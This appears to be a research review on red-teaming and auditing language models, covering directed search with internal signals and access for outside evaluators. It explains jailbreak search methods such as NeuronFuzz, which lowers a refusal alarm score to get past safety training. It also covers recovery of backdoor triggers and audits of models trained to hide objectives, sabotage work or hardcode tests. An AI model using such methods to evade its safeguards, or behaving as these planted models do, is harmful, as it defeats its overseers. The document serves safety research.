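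This is good evidence that a strongly activating prompt usually contains the feature's pattern. It doesn't show how the model would answer, because Cardoso and colleagues did not measure behaviour. Fluency also matters more in red-teaming, since testers want prompts that real users might write and that simple filters for odd text would not block. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that a classifier can tell optimised prompts from natural ones by the model's activations, although removing the distinguishing features disturbed the model's predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt in most layers.

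### From activation to behaviour

ContextBench also includes tasks where the goal is to change the model's output. In 500 of them, the method rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. One story describes a politician's healthcare plan, and the method must make "rash" a more likely description of the plan than "sound". EPO produced a jumbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. The score rose as intended, but the story did not imply that the plan was hasty.

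Graham and colleagues checked a sample of 20 stories for shortcuts of this kind. EPO and GCG had each inserted the target word in 8 of the 20, and EPO-Assist had done so in 2. Thompson and colleagues had earlier had to reject any prompt containing the target word, because the search otherwise often repeated it several times. A filter can block a shortcut only after someone has noticed it.

The remaining tasks use ten models with planted behaviours. One group answers science questions wrongly when a password appears in the prompt. Each method is given the behaviour and has to recover the trigger, using a search rewarded for making the tokens of the unwanted output more likely. For one-token passwords, EPO recovered the trigger in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 prompts per method, that is two or three successes for EPO and one for GCG. Neither method recovered any password of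 two or three tokens.

Graham and colleagues explain that the score barely changes until the whole password is present. Unlike libFuzzer on the "HI!" program, these searches are not rewarded for a correct first token, so they must guess the whole password at once. A continuous internal score is useful only if it changes as prompts get closer to triggering the fault.

Graham and colleagues studied a model that gave wrong answers when a system log suggested an audit. They trained a linear probe on labelled examples of this trigger, then used EPO to find prompts that pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction. These prompts drew out the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases, whereas rewarding the output tokens had produced nothing resembling the trigger. Because the probe needed examples of the trigger, this search could only find more triggers like those the testers already had.

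### A score that falls as jailbreaks succeed

NeuronFuzz applies directed search to jailbreaks, but in reverse. Instead of activating a safety feature, it rewards prompts that weaken one. The alarm score that Xu and colleagues use is a logistic regression on the activations of their selected neurons:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z(x)+b)}}$$

Here $z(x)$ contains the rescaled activations of the selected neurons on prompt $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The score lies between 0 and 1. Across the five models tested, average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.013 for harmless prompts and from 0.976 to 0.999 for plain harmful requests.

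To test whether the score predicts success, Xu and colleagues took 4,000 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, sorted them by score into ten groups and calculated the attack success rate in each group. Groups with lower scores tended to have higher success rates. The rank correlation was −0.976 on Gemma-3-4B, −0.964 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and −0.927 on DeepSeek-R1-14B.

These correlations are each based on ten group averages rather than 4,000 prompts, so they are less impressive than they look. If the success rate rose steadily from 10% in the highest-scoring group to 19% in the lowest, the correlation would be a perfect −1, even though 81% of the prompts in the lowest-scoring group would still fail. The average scores of successful and failed prompts are more informative. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, they were 0.557 and 0.937, a wide gap.

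Xu and colleagues left two models out of the correlation because they had too few successes. Only 1.20% of prompts succeeded on Gemma-4-E4B and 0.35% on GPT-OSS-20B, or about 48 and 14 prompts. Successful prompts did have lower average scores on both models. But a search most needs an internal score on models that refuse nearly everything, where the evidence for the ranking is most limited.

Xu and colleagues also tested the search itself on 100 harmful requests, generating an answer only to the final prompt for each request. The table compares NeuronFuzz with the best of four other methods. It also compares NeuronFuzz's average time per success with that of PAIR, in which a second language model refines prompts using the target's answers.

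| Target model | Requests with a confirmed jailbreak, NeuronFuzz | Best other method | Seconds per success, NeuronFuzz | Seconds per success, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 100% | 94% | 64.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 97% | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76% | 49% | 56.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 48% | 72.5 | 44.7 |

The internal score made a large difference on the two models that refuse most prompts, as expected from the argument about sparse feedback, but little difference on the three easier models, where other methods already succeeded on nearly every request.

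PAIR took less time per success than NeuronFuzz on three of the five models, although its average on GPT-OSS-20B covers only the 43% of requests on which it succeeded, probably the easier ones. NeuronFuzz's times exclude building the alarm score, which took about 18.5 minutes per model. Spreading that over 100 requests adds about 11 seconds to each, enough to put PAIR ahead on all five models. In a longer campaign, the set-up would add less time per request.

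Two sets of controls help to show what the signal contributes. The first, on GPT-OSS-20B, changed only the feedback and gave every version 100 rounds instead of 20:

| Feedback | Requests with a confirmed jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Success or failure of the answer | 4% |
| Alarm score, used only to rank prompts | 21% |
| Alarm score, with its gradient also showing which parts of the prompt matter | 99% |

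This compares the same search with and without the signal, as proposed in the first section. Ranking prompts by the score helped, but most of the gain came from using the score's gradient, which a yes-or-no verdict can't provide.

The second set, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varied how the neurons were chosen. With randomly chosen neurons, the score's correlation with success was 0.121 and the search succeeded on 16% of requests. With neurons chosen by a simpler statistical ranking, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well as the full method (an ROC-AUC of 0.974 against 0.989) but guided the search less well, with success on 82% of requests instead of 100%.

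### A score that predicts later misbehaviour

The alarm score describes the prompt as it stands. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, instead estimate where a conversation is heading. They work with automated audits, in which one model plays the user over several turns and a judge model scores how far the target shows a named behaviour, such as flattery or blackmail. From finished audits they calculate a value for each point in a conversation:

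$$V(s)=r(s)+0.9\times\text{average } V \text{ of the next turns tried}$$

Here $r(s)$ is the judge's score at that point. If a conversation scores 0, 0 and then 1 on its third turn, the three values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the early turns get credit for leading to the behaviour. A linear probe learns to predict these values from the target's activations, and the audit continues the conversations with the highest predicted values.

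Across 18 behaviours and three sizes of Gemma 3, a branching search guided by a probe raised the highest judge score in an audit by about 50% over Petri, a standard auditing tool, with the same number of tokens. Part of that gain comes from the branching search itself, which beat Petri at every model size even when Jao and Lampinen chose the surviving branches at random. They report that choosing branches with the probe improved results further and worked about as well as choosing them with a judge model, which needs more compute.

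Jao and Lampinen also passed conversations from a smaller, less well-behaved model through the target and trained the probe on the target's activations, with the original judge scores as labels. This helps when the target seldom misbehaves, because its own conversations would supply few positive examples.

### Why these signals do not measure coverage

None of these scores rewards exploration. Suppose a search has already found one jailbreak and now compares a rewording of it, with an alarm score of 0.40, and a prompt that exploits an unrelated weakness, with a score of 0.55. The search prefers the rewording because its alarm score is lower. A search guided by a coverage signal would discard the rewording because it adds no new coverage.

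Most of the methods spread out their search in some way. EPO restarts from a single surviving prompt every 30 rounds, ADAPT keeps separate groups, and NeuronFuzz's scheduler balances new prompts against promising ones. These steps stop the search from getting stuck, but every branch still searches for the same internal state.

The harm must also be specified before the search begins. NeuronFuzz needs labelled harmful requests to build its score and a list of requests to test, and the value probes need a judge for each behaviour. NeuronFuzz's discoveries are ways past the target's refusal of requests that somebody had already written. RACC also depends on known harms, although it rewards a test suite for covering a range of them.

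Counting successes by request avoids counting rewordings of one request twice, but even 100 successful requests may represent few distinct faults. When Xu and colleagues optimised templates to work on many requests at once, the best five together succeeded on 82% of requests for Gemma-4-E4B and at least 90% for each of the other models.

Testers could use directed search to fill gaps that a coverage measure reveals. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so searching for prompts that activate the 214 missing features in the toxicity study by Li and colleagues would take nearly five hours. Covering a dictionary of 65,536 features would take about two months. These times are for ten-token prompts on a two-billion-parameter model, and a large model would take far longer. Testers would then have to check whether any of the new prompts exposed a failure.

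Directed search also works for faults that depend on an unusual combination, provided someone thinks of the combination. Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that activated two features at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, and obtained text that included "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. DeepXplore's clown could be found the same way, by searching for noses and red together. A search with an undirected signal would not require someone to choose the pair.

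### Satisfying the score without the behaviour

A prompt search favours prompts that score well, even when the score is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 candidate prompts would succeed, and all 20 score well along with 5% of the other 980, then 69 prompts score well but only 29% of them work. Optimising harder can lower that share, because the search may move towards prompts whose high scores are wrong.

With the password models in ContextBench, for example, some of EPO's prompts made the model answer wrongly without containing the trigger. They placed a different question before the real one or redirected the model to another task. Someone counting wrong answers would record these prompts as successes, although they had only distracted the model and had not activated the hidden behaviour.

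The alarm score has a similar weakness. Harmless prompts score close to zero, while successful jailbreaks averaged between 0.49 and 0.63, so the lowest scores belong to prompts that the model takes to be harmless, perhaps because the request has lost its meaning. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the harmful request fixed while they edit the text around it, but the model could still misread the request. Their own detector for successful jailbreaks flags scores near 0.5 and treats those near zero as harmless. On Gemma-4-E4B, the search ended without a confirmed jailbreak for 24 of the 100 requests.

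Dictionary features add another source of error, because small edits can activate a feature without adding its concept to the text.

Testers can catch most false finds by generating the target's answer and judging it. In the example above, they would generate 69 answers instead of 1,000, so the internal score still saves most of the work. NeuronFuzz confirms each find with one answer, which two judge models check, and a person settles disagreements. LLM-Fuzzer, which uses the judge's verdict as feedback throughout the search, needed between 180 and 304 answers per success.

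The right check depends on what the tester claims to have found. For a jailbreak, the tester should confirm that the answer is harmful, since a model can avoid refusing and still give nothing useful. For a planted behaviour, the tester should repeat the question without the suspected trigger and confirm that the model then answers the question it was asked. A search guided by value probes also needs an independent judge, because the probe is trained on a judge model's scores and may learn that model's mistakes.

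Checking outputs does not reveal the failures that the search missed because of the score. Some requests may get past a model while its alarm score stays high, and others may involve a harm that none of the selected neurons respond to. Testers can estimate how common the first kind is by also generating answers for a random sample of high-scoring prompts, as Xu and colleagues did when they measured success across all ten score groups. Testing for the second kind requires prompts from outside the list of known harms, and a score built from that list does not help find them.

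## Audits of models with planted behaviours, with and without internal tools

Testers who don't know what faults a model has can't tell how many they missed. Researchers avoid this problem by training a behaviour into a model, keeping it secret from the auditors, and recording how often the auditors identify it. If auditors with internal tools succeed more often than auditors who only exchange messages with the model, the tools helped them find something that nobody had described to them.

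### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic ran a well-known exercise of this kind in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Anthropic's Claude model that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. One of the biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers trained this version of Claude to pursue high scores from reward models instead of what people want, and then to hide this objective when questioned.

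Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. The three teams with the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it. Auditors also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model was processing its objective, even on harmless queries. The United Nations University describes auditors using such activations to link the model's odd answers to the training data about the biases.

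The game is weak evidence that internal features in particular help auditors. The teams with the weights also had the training data, which described the biases, so they could have found the objective by searching the text. With the weights, researchers could also make the model write the user's next message, which doesn't require reading activations. The model had been trained to conceal its objective only in its own answers, so the simulated user sometimes revealed it. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, it would have been the team without the weights a quarter of the time.

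Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often became fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42%. Repetition alone could explain the gain, since four independent runs at 13% would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The researchers report that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to finding the objective. They also developed the agent on this task, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

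### A feature linked to the hidden objective

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the open chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They tested it with the simulated user and with a prompt that makes the model continue a third-person description of the assistant. These methods, which rely only on outputs, had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively in the original game. In the replication, both almost always failed once the researchers had trained the model not to disclose the biases.

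They then used a dictionary that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, before the objective was planted. They summed each feature's activation on the token that introduces the model's answer, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these activated wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also activated on the training documents that described the biases. A dictionary's features can therefore respond to a behaviour that the model learned after the dictionary was trained.

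An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. On ordinary text it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, so a label based on that text would not have mentioned reward models. The researchers recognised its importance because they knew the objective, and they were unsure whether it would have helped an audit team.

A small forum study, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared answers in which a deceptive open model concealed its behaviour with answers in which it confessed. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 43 features differed. The study has the same limitation, because someone first had to know which answers were concealing something. The difference disappeared when the study pooled features over the whole conversation instead of the model's answers alone.

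### The AuditBench models and investigator

An audit of one model with one objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for *AuditBench*, covering 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular setting. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

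The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by varying two stages of training. They planted the behaviour either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to disclose the behaviour, either by supervised training on answers that reveal nothing or by KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this second stage, models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations.

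The investigator is an agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it has one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model counts the audit as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Ten guesses about common faults such as flattery could include the right one by luck, and a control agent that guessed without querying the target would show how often that happens. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for 896 audits per configuration.

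### Success rates by tool

The black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target. Prefilling forces an answer to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the target write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent receives all the results. Petri, the standard auditing tool that Jao and Lampinen compared with their search, supplies 50 ready-made conversations. The table gives the success rate over all 56 models for each configuration with a published overall figure.

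| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Scaffolding raised success by about 17 to 23 points, although it only supplies varied inputs and leaves the sampling method unchanged. Part of the gain comes from agents using the tool more often, rather than from the variety of inputs. When agents had the plain text-completion tool, they never called it in two thirds of runs.

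The white-box tools read or alter the target's internal state. They include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The logit lens converts a middle layer's hidden states into predictions of the next token. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Both kinds of steering add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model answers.

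The value of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On document-trained models with supervised training against disclosure, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On demonstration-trained models with the same training against disclosure, the two success rates were within one point. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones. Each tool had 224 runs on each type of model, so chance alone could shift a success rate by about three points, and most of these differences are small by that standard.

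Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two types of document-trained model, far beyond chance. But text completion suits these models because they learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest type, which was trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

### What the feature lists contributed

The sparse-autoencoder tool gives the agent a fixed list of feature labels. To make the list, the researchers ran each target on 50 generic prompts and recorded the 50 strongest features at each token. They then used a language model to discard features about grammar, along with token positions where the features had no common theme. The agent can't request features for its own prompts.

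The feature list helped most on the document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the feature list, which included features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The seven extra successes with the feature list raise its average success rate over the 14 models of that type by only about three percentage points, and the researchers found that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit across all types.

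None of the white-box tools helped on the model that always praises Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The fixed prompts probably never mentioned Anthropic, so any features linked to the behaviour would likely have stayed inactive.

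In another case, the agents misread the right clue in the feature list. The planted behaviour was to write code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the hardcoding.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools looked useful when their raw output was scored without an agent, but did not improve audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Steering towards honesty made audits worse, because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agents followed these false leads. The gap may narrow with more capable investigators. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports a similar result from other work, in which activation oracles and related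 tools gave interpretability agents no clear gains.

### Reading features and searching with them

In these results, a list of features from 50 fixed prompts helped the agent less than running up to 100 new prompts at a time. This isn't an equal comparison of internal signals and outputs, because the tools differ in the number and variety of prompts as well as in what the agent sees. Each configuration also gave the agent only one additional tool, so it could never read the features that the scaffolded prompts activated.

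None of the configurations used features as a coverage signal. A fuzzer restricted to 50 fixed inputs would find few bugs however well it measured coverage. An experiment on the AuditBench models could test whether such a signal helps. Two versions of the scaffolded generator would get the same number of answers from the target. One would choose at random which prompts to vary next, and the other would favour prompts that activated features no earlier prompt had. With 896 audits each, a difference of five percentage points would be roughly twice the standard error. Another useful comparison would be a prompt writer trained on outputs alone, like the investigator agents that Chowdhury and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in 2025.

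The feature dictionary could limit the result. AuditBench used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that Goodfire had removed many harmful features before release. Some of the manual reading could be automated. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finds features statistically and repeatedly refines their explanations, and includes a safety case study on refusals. The agent improves the feature labels, but a coverage search would also need a rule for choosing the next prompt.

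### Audits before release

Developers also audit models that they plan to release. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and flags worrying ones. In tests it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged. The agent with interpretability tools also examined real models. In one published example on a test model, it used those tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. A single chosen example can't show how often internal signals supply the hypothesis.

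Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and used two harmless versions as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A human auditor used these results to classify all five models correctly in two hours, and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

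The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into a report and average scores. The outputs contained what the auditor needed, so in this test an internal signal would have been most useful for deciding which conversations to read. The test was also easy for an output-based audit because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

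### Differences between planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find with internal tools than natural ones. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after such training inferred what the training was about more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. A natural fault may develop gradually throughout training, with no single change to look for.

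Planted behaviours can make output-based tools look better too. Forty thousand documents describing a behaviour give a text-completion tool text to reproduce, but a natural fault seldom comes with a written description. The models trained on demonstrations avoid this problem, and both kinds of tool did much worse on them.

In other ways, the planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained every AuditBench model to resist disclosure, while a habit like Tulu-3's stock phrase appears openly in the answers. The scoring also counts only the planted behaviour, so an agent that instead reported a real fault in the original Llama model would fail the audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to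 natural behaviours.

AuditBench's first set of KTO models also had an accidental fault. About 11% of their training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been, so the models learned to add invented user replies to their own answers. This happened in about a fifth of the 11,060 audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues later scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. They found the fault by having a language model read the transcripts, though an undirected internal signal might well have reacted to such unusual text.

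## What access outside testers have to model internals

Testers can use a model's internal signals only if the developer lets them read those signals. Nearly all the experiments on internal signals used open-weight models, which anyone can download, or took place inside the company that built the model. Outside testers of the leading commercial models have mostly worked with prompts, answers and documents.

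### What each signal requires

The table lists what a tester has to read from the model to compute each kind of signal, and what else the tester needs.

| Signal | From the model | Besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the prompt text, counts of harm categories | Nothing | A sentence encoder, or category labels |
| Neuron coverage, top-k coverage, neural coverage, TensorFuzz's distance rule | Activations | Nothing |
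| K-multisection and boundary coverage, surprise | Activations | Training data, or statistics computed from it |
| Importance-driven and neuron path coverage | Activations and weights, sometimes gradients | Training data |
| RACC's safety directions | Hidden states at a few layers | About 50 to 100 harmful prompts |
| Feature coverage | Hidden states | A trained dictionary and a reference collection |
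| Value probes | Activations | Conversations that a judge has scored |
| Search towards a chosen neuron, feature or alarm score | Activations and gradients | Labelled examples, if the score is learned |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as output token probabilities, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, which lets auditors run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. With this access, a tester could compute every signal in the table except those that need training data.

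Labels such as "grey-box" are imprecise. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators. It defines grey-box access to include observing neuron activations, but Access Level 2, which is based on grey-box access, lists only fine-tuning, sampling controls, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters. Activations appear only at Access Level 3. A tester with Level 2 access could therefore use LeCov's criteria for the model's uncertainty, which need only output probabilities, but could not compute plain neuron coverage.

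Even Level 3 doesn't include the raw training data, only a detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer curated them. For criteria that depend on each neuron's training range, the developer could compute the lowest and highest activations once and share them. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, the file would take about one megabyte. It would not be enough to compute surprise, which requires the individual training activations.

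Training a dictionary takes the most data from the model. One layer's hidden states for a billion tokens, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, fill about 8 terabytes. A developer is unlikely to export that much, so the tester would have to train the dictionary on the developer's computers or use one the developer had already trained.

Testers also need time, because they have to find the useful layers of an unfamiliar model by experiment. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and they report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

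### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. There are too many possible inputs to search, so auditors have to guess which prompts to try, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, in which a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. Black-box auditors usually can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test prompts can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

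White-box access also lets auditors use gradients to construct attacks, including unintelligible strings that a person would never think to write. They can alter the hidden states directly to see whether the model misbehaves, or fine-tune the model to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues add that many black-box attacks depend on white-box work. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising strings on open models and then trying them on these closed models.

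Most of NeuronFuzz's gain came from gradients, which is fairly strong evidence that they are useful. The auditing game and AuditBench gave weaker evidence that reading activations helps an auditor.

Reading a model's internal states may be less conclusive than Casper and colleagues suggest, as one of their examples shows. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to detect from the model's internal representations whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, it would be good evidence that the model can't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a capable language model will almost always represent something the user has just told it, so the classifier would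 succeed and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model uses the information to pander.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it carries fewer risks than stronger access. Black-box tests work on a model of any design, whereas a tester would need a new sparse-autoencoder dictionary for each model. Their results also describe how the system behaves in practice, while a prompt that lowers an internal alarm score may still fail against the deployed product. The disagreement with Casper and colleagues is limited, since they accept that queries are useful and this paper leaves open when auditors need more access.

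The most successful tools in AuditBench, such as scaffolded text completion, don't read the model's internal states, but an ordinary chat interface may not allow them. A developer could support these tools without exposing any weights or activations.

Casper and colleagues also make an argument about institutions that doesn't depend on how well any particular tool works. Early practice tends to become the rule, so if audits begin as black-box tests, regulators may adopt black-box testing as the standard. A weak audit can also do harm by giving the public false confidence in a system.

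### Security, secrecy and the replies

Developers mainly object that deeper access could leak the model or the methods behind it. Charnock and colleagues explain that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model, and that even token probabilities can reveal the size of its hidden states. Evaluators could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or carry what they learn at one company to a competitor. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

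Attackers can also target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models (a password for automated access) and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. Auditors could submit their analyses through an application programming interface (API) and have them run on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave those servers. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they visit. Contracts, confidentiality rules and penalties could also discourage leaks, as they do in financial auditing. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors,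 because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

The legal and physical safeguards have long histories in other industries. The API is less certain, and Casper and colleagues call its design an open research problem. Some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parameters even if the API never returned the weights alone. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure that would let developers object to specific requests and get a ruling.

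Secrecy also affects what evaluators can report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in October 2026 in which, according to two people familiar with them, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Confidentiality could be a particular problem for internal signals, because a list of the features that a prompt set failed to activate contains information about how the model works. The company might want to redact that list, which is evidence for the coverage score.

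### What the law and voluntary commitments provide

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and companies that refuse face fines.

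The European Commission's newer *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, spells out those technical means. It lists model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation doesn't use the word "activations", but a tester with the weights and suitable computers can calculate activations and gradients, and hidden states are a natural example of a system state. The Commission may use these powers in a particular investigation, but they give independent researchers no general right to examine a model.

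Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least black-box access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. They class access to activations and gradients among the "more innovative" practices that a company may offer. They acknowledge that the Code is open to other interpretations.

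Executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's account doesn't specify any level of access.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised that month to let evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and could observe training and speak to staff. OpenAI's arrangements were less developed, and in October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed the level of access among the questions still open across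 the industry.

Anthropic gave more detail on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

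Neither report mentions weights or activations. If Anthropic's risk teams can run interpretability tools, METR may be able to run them too. But excluding the architecture could limit this, because raw hidden states reveal the number and width of the model's layers. An interface that returned only labelled features would hide both, so METR might have access to features but not to hidden states. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrowly defined reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

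### What evaluators have received in practice

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests several companies' models before release. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of the filters that screen prompts and answers, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. A tester could use these scores as a directed signal, much like NeuronFuzz's alarm score, although they describe the filter and not the model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so confidential arrangements could have gone further.

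METR's earlier work relied mostly on other kinds of evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, also draws on a version of the report that includes five passages Anthropic removed before publication, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

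METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, also found some. These exercises show that outsiders can find faults by working inside a company, but they don't show whether access to activations would have helped.

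The table gives the position on weights and activations for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| EU implementing regulation of July 2026 | Included, if the Commission asks | Not named, but probably included in "system state" |
| EU Code of Practice, as Charnock and colleagues read it | Left open | Optional |
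| White House accord, as NPR reports it | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| Anthropic's employee-level access for METR | Unmentioned, with architecture excluded | Unmentioned, with architecture excluded |
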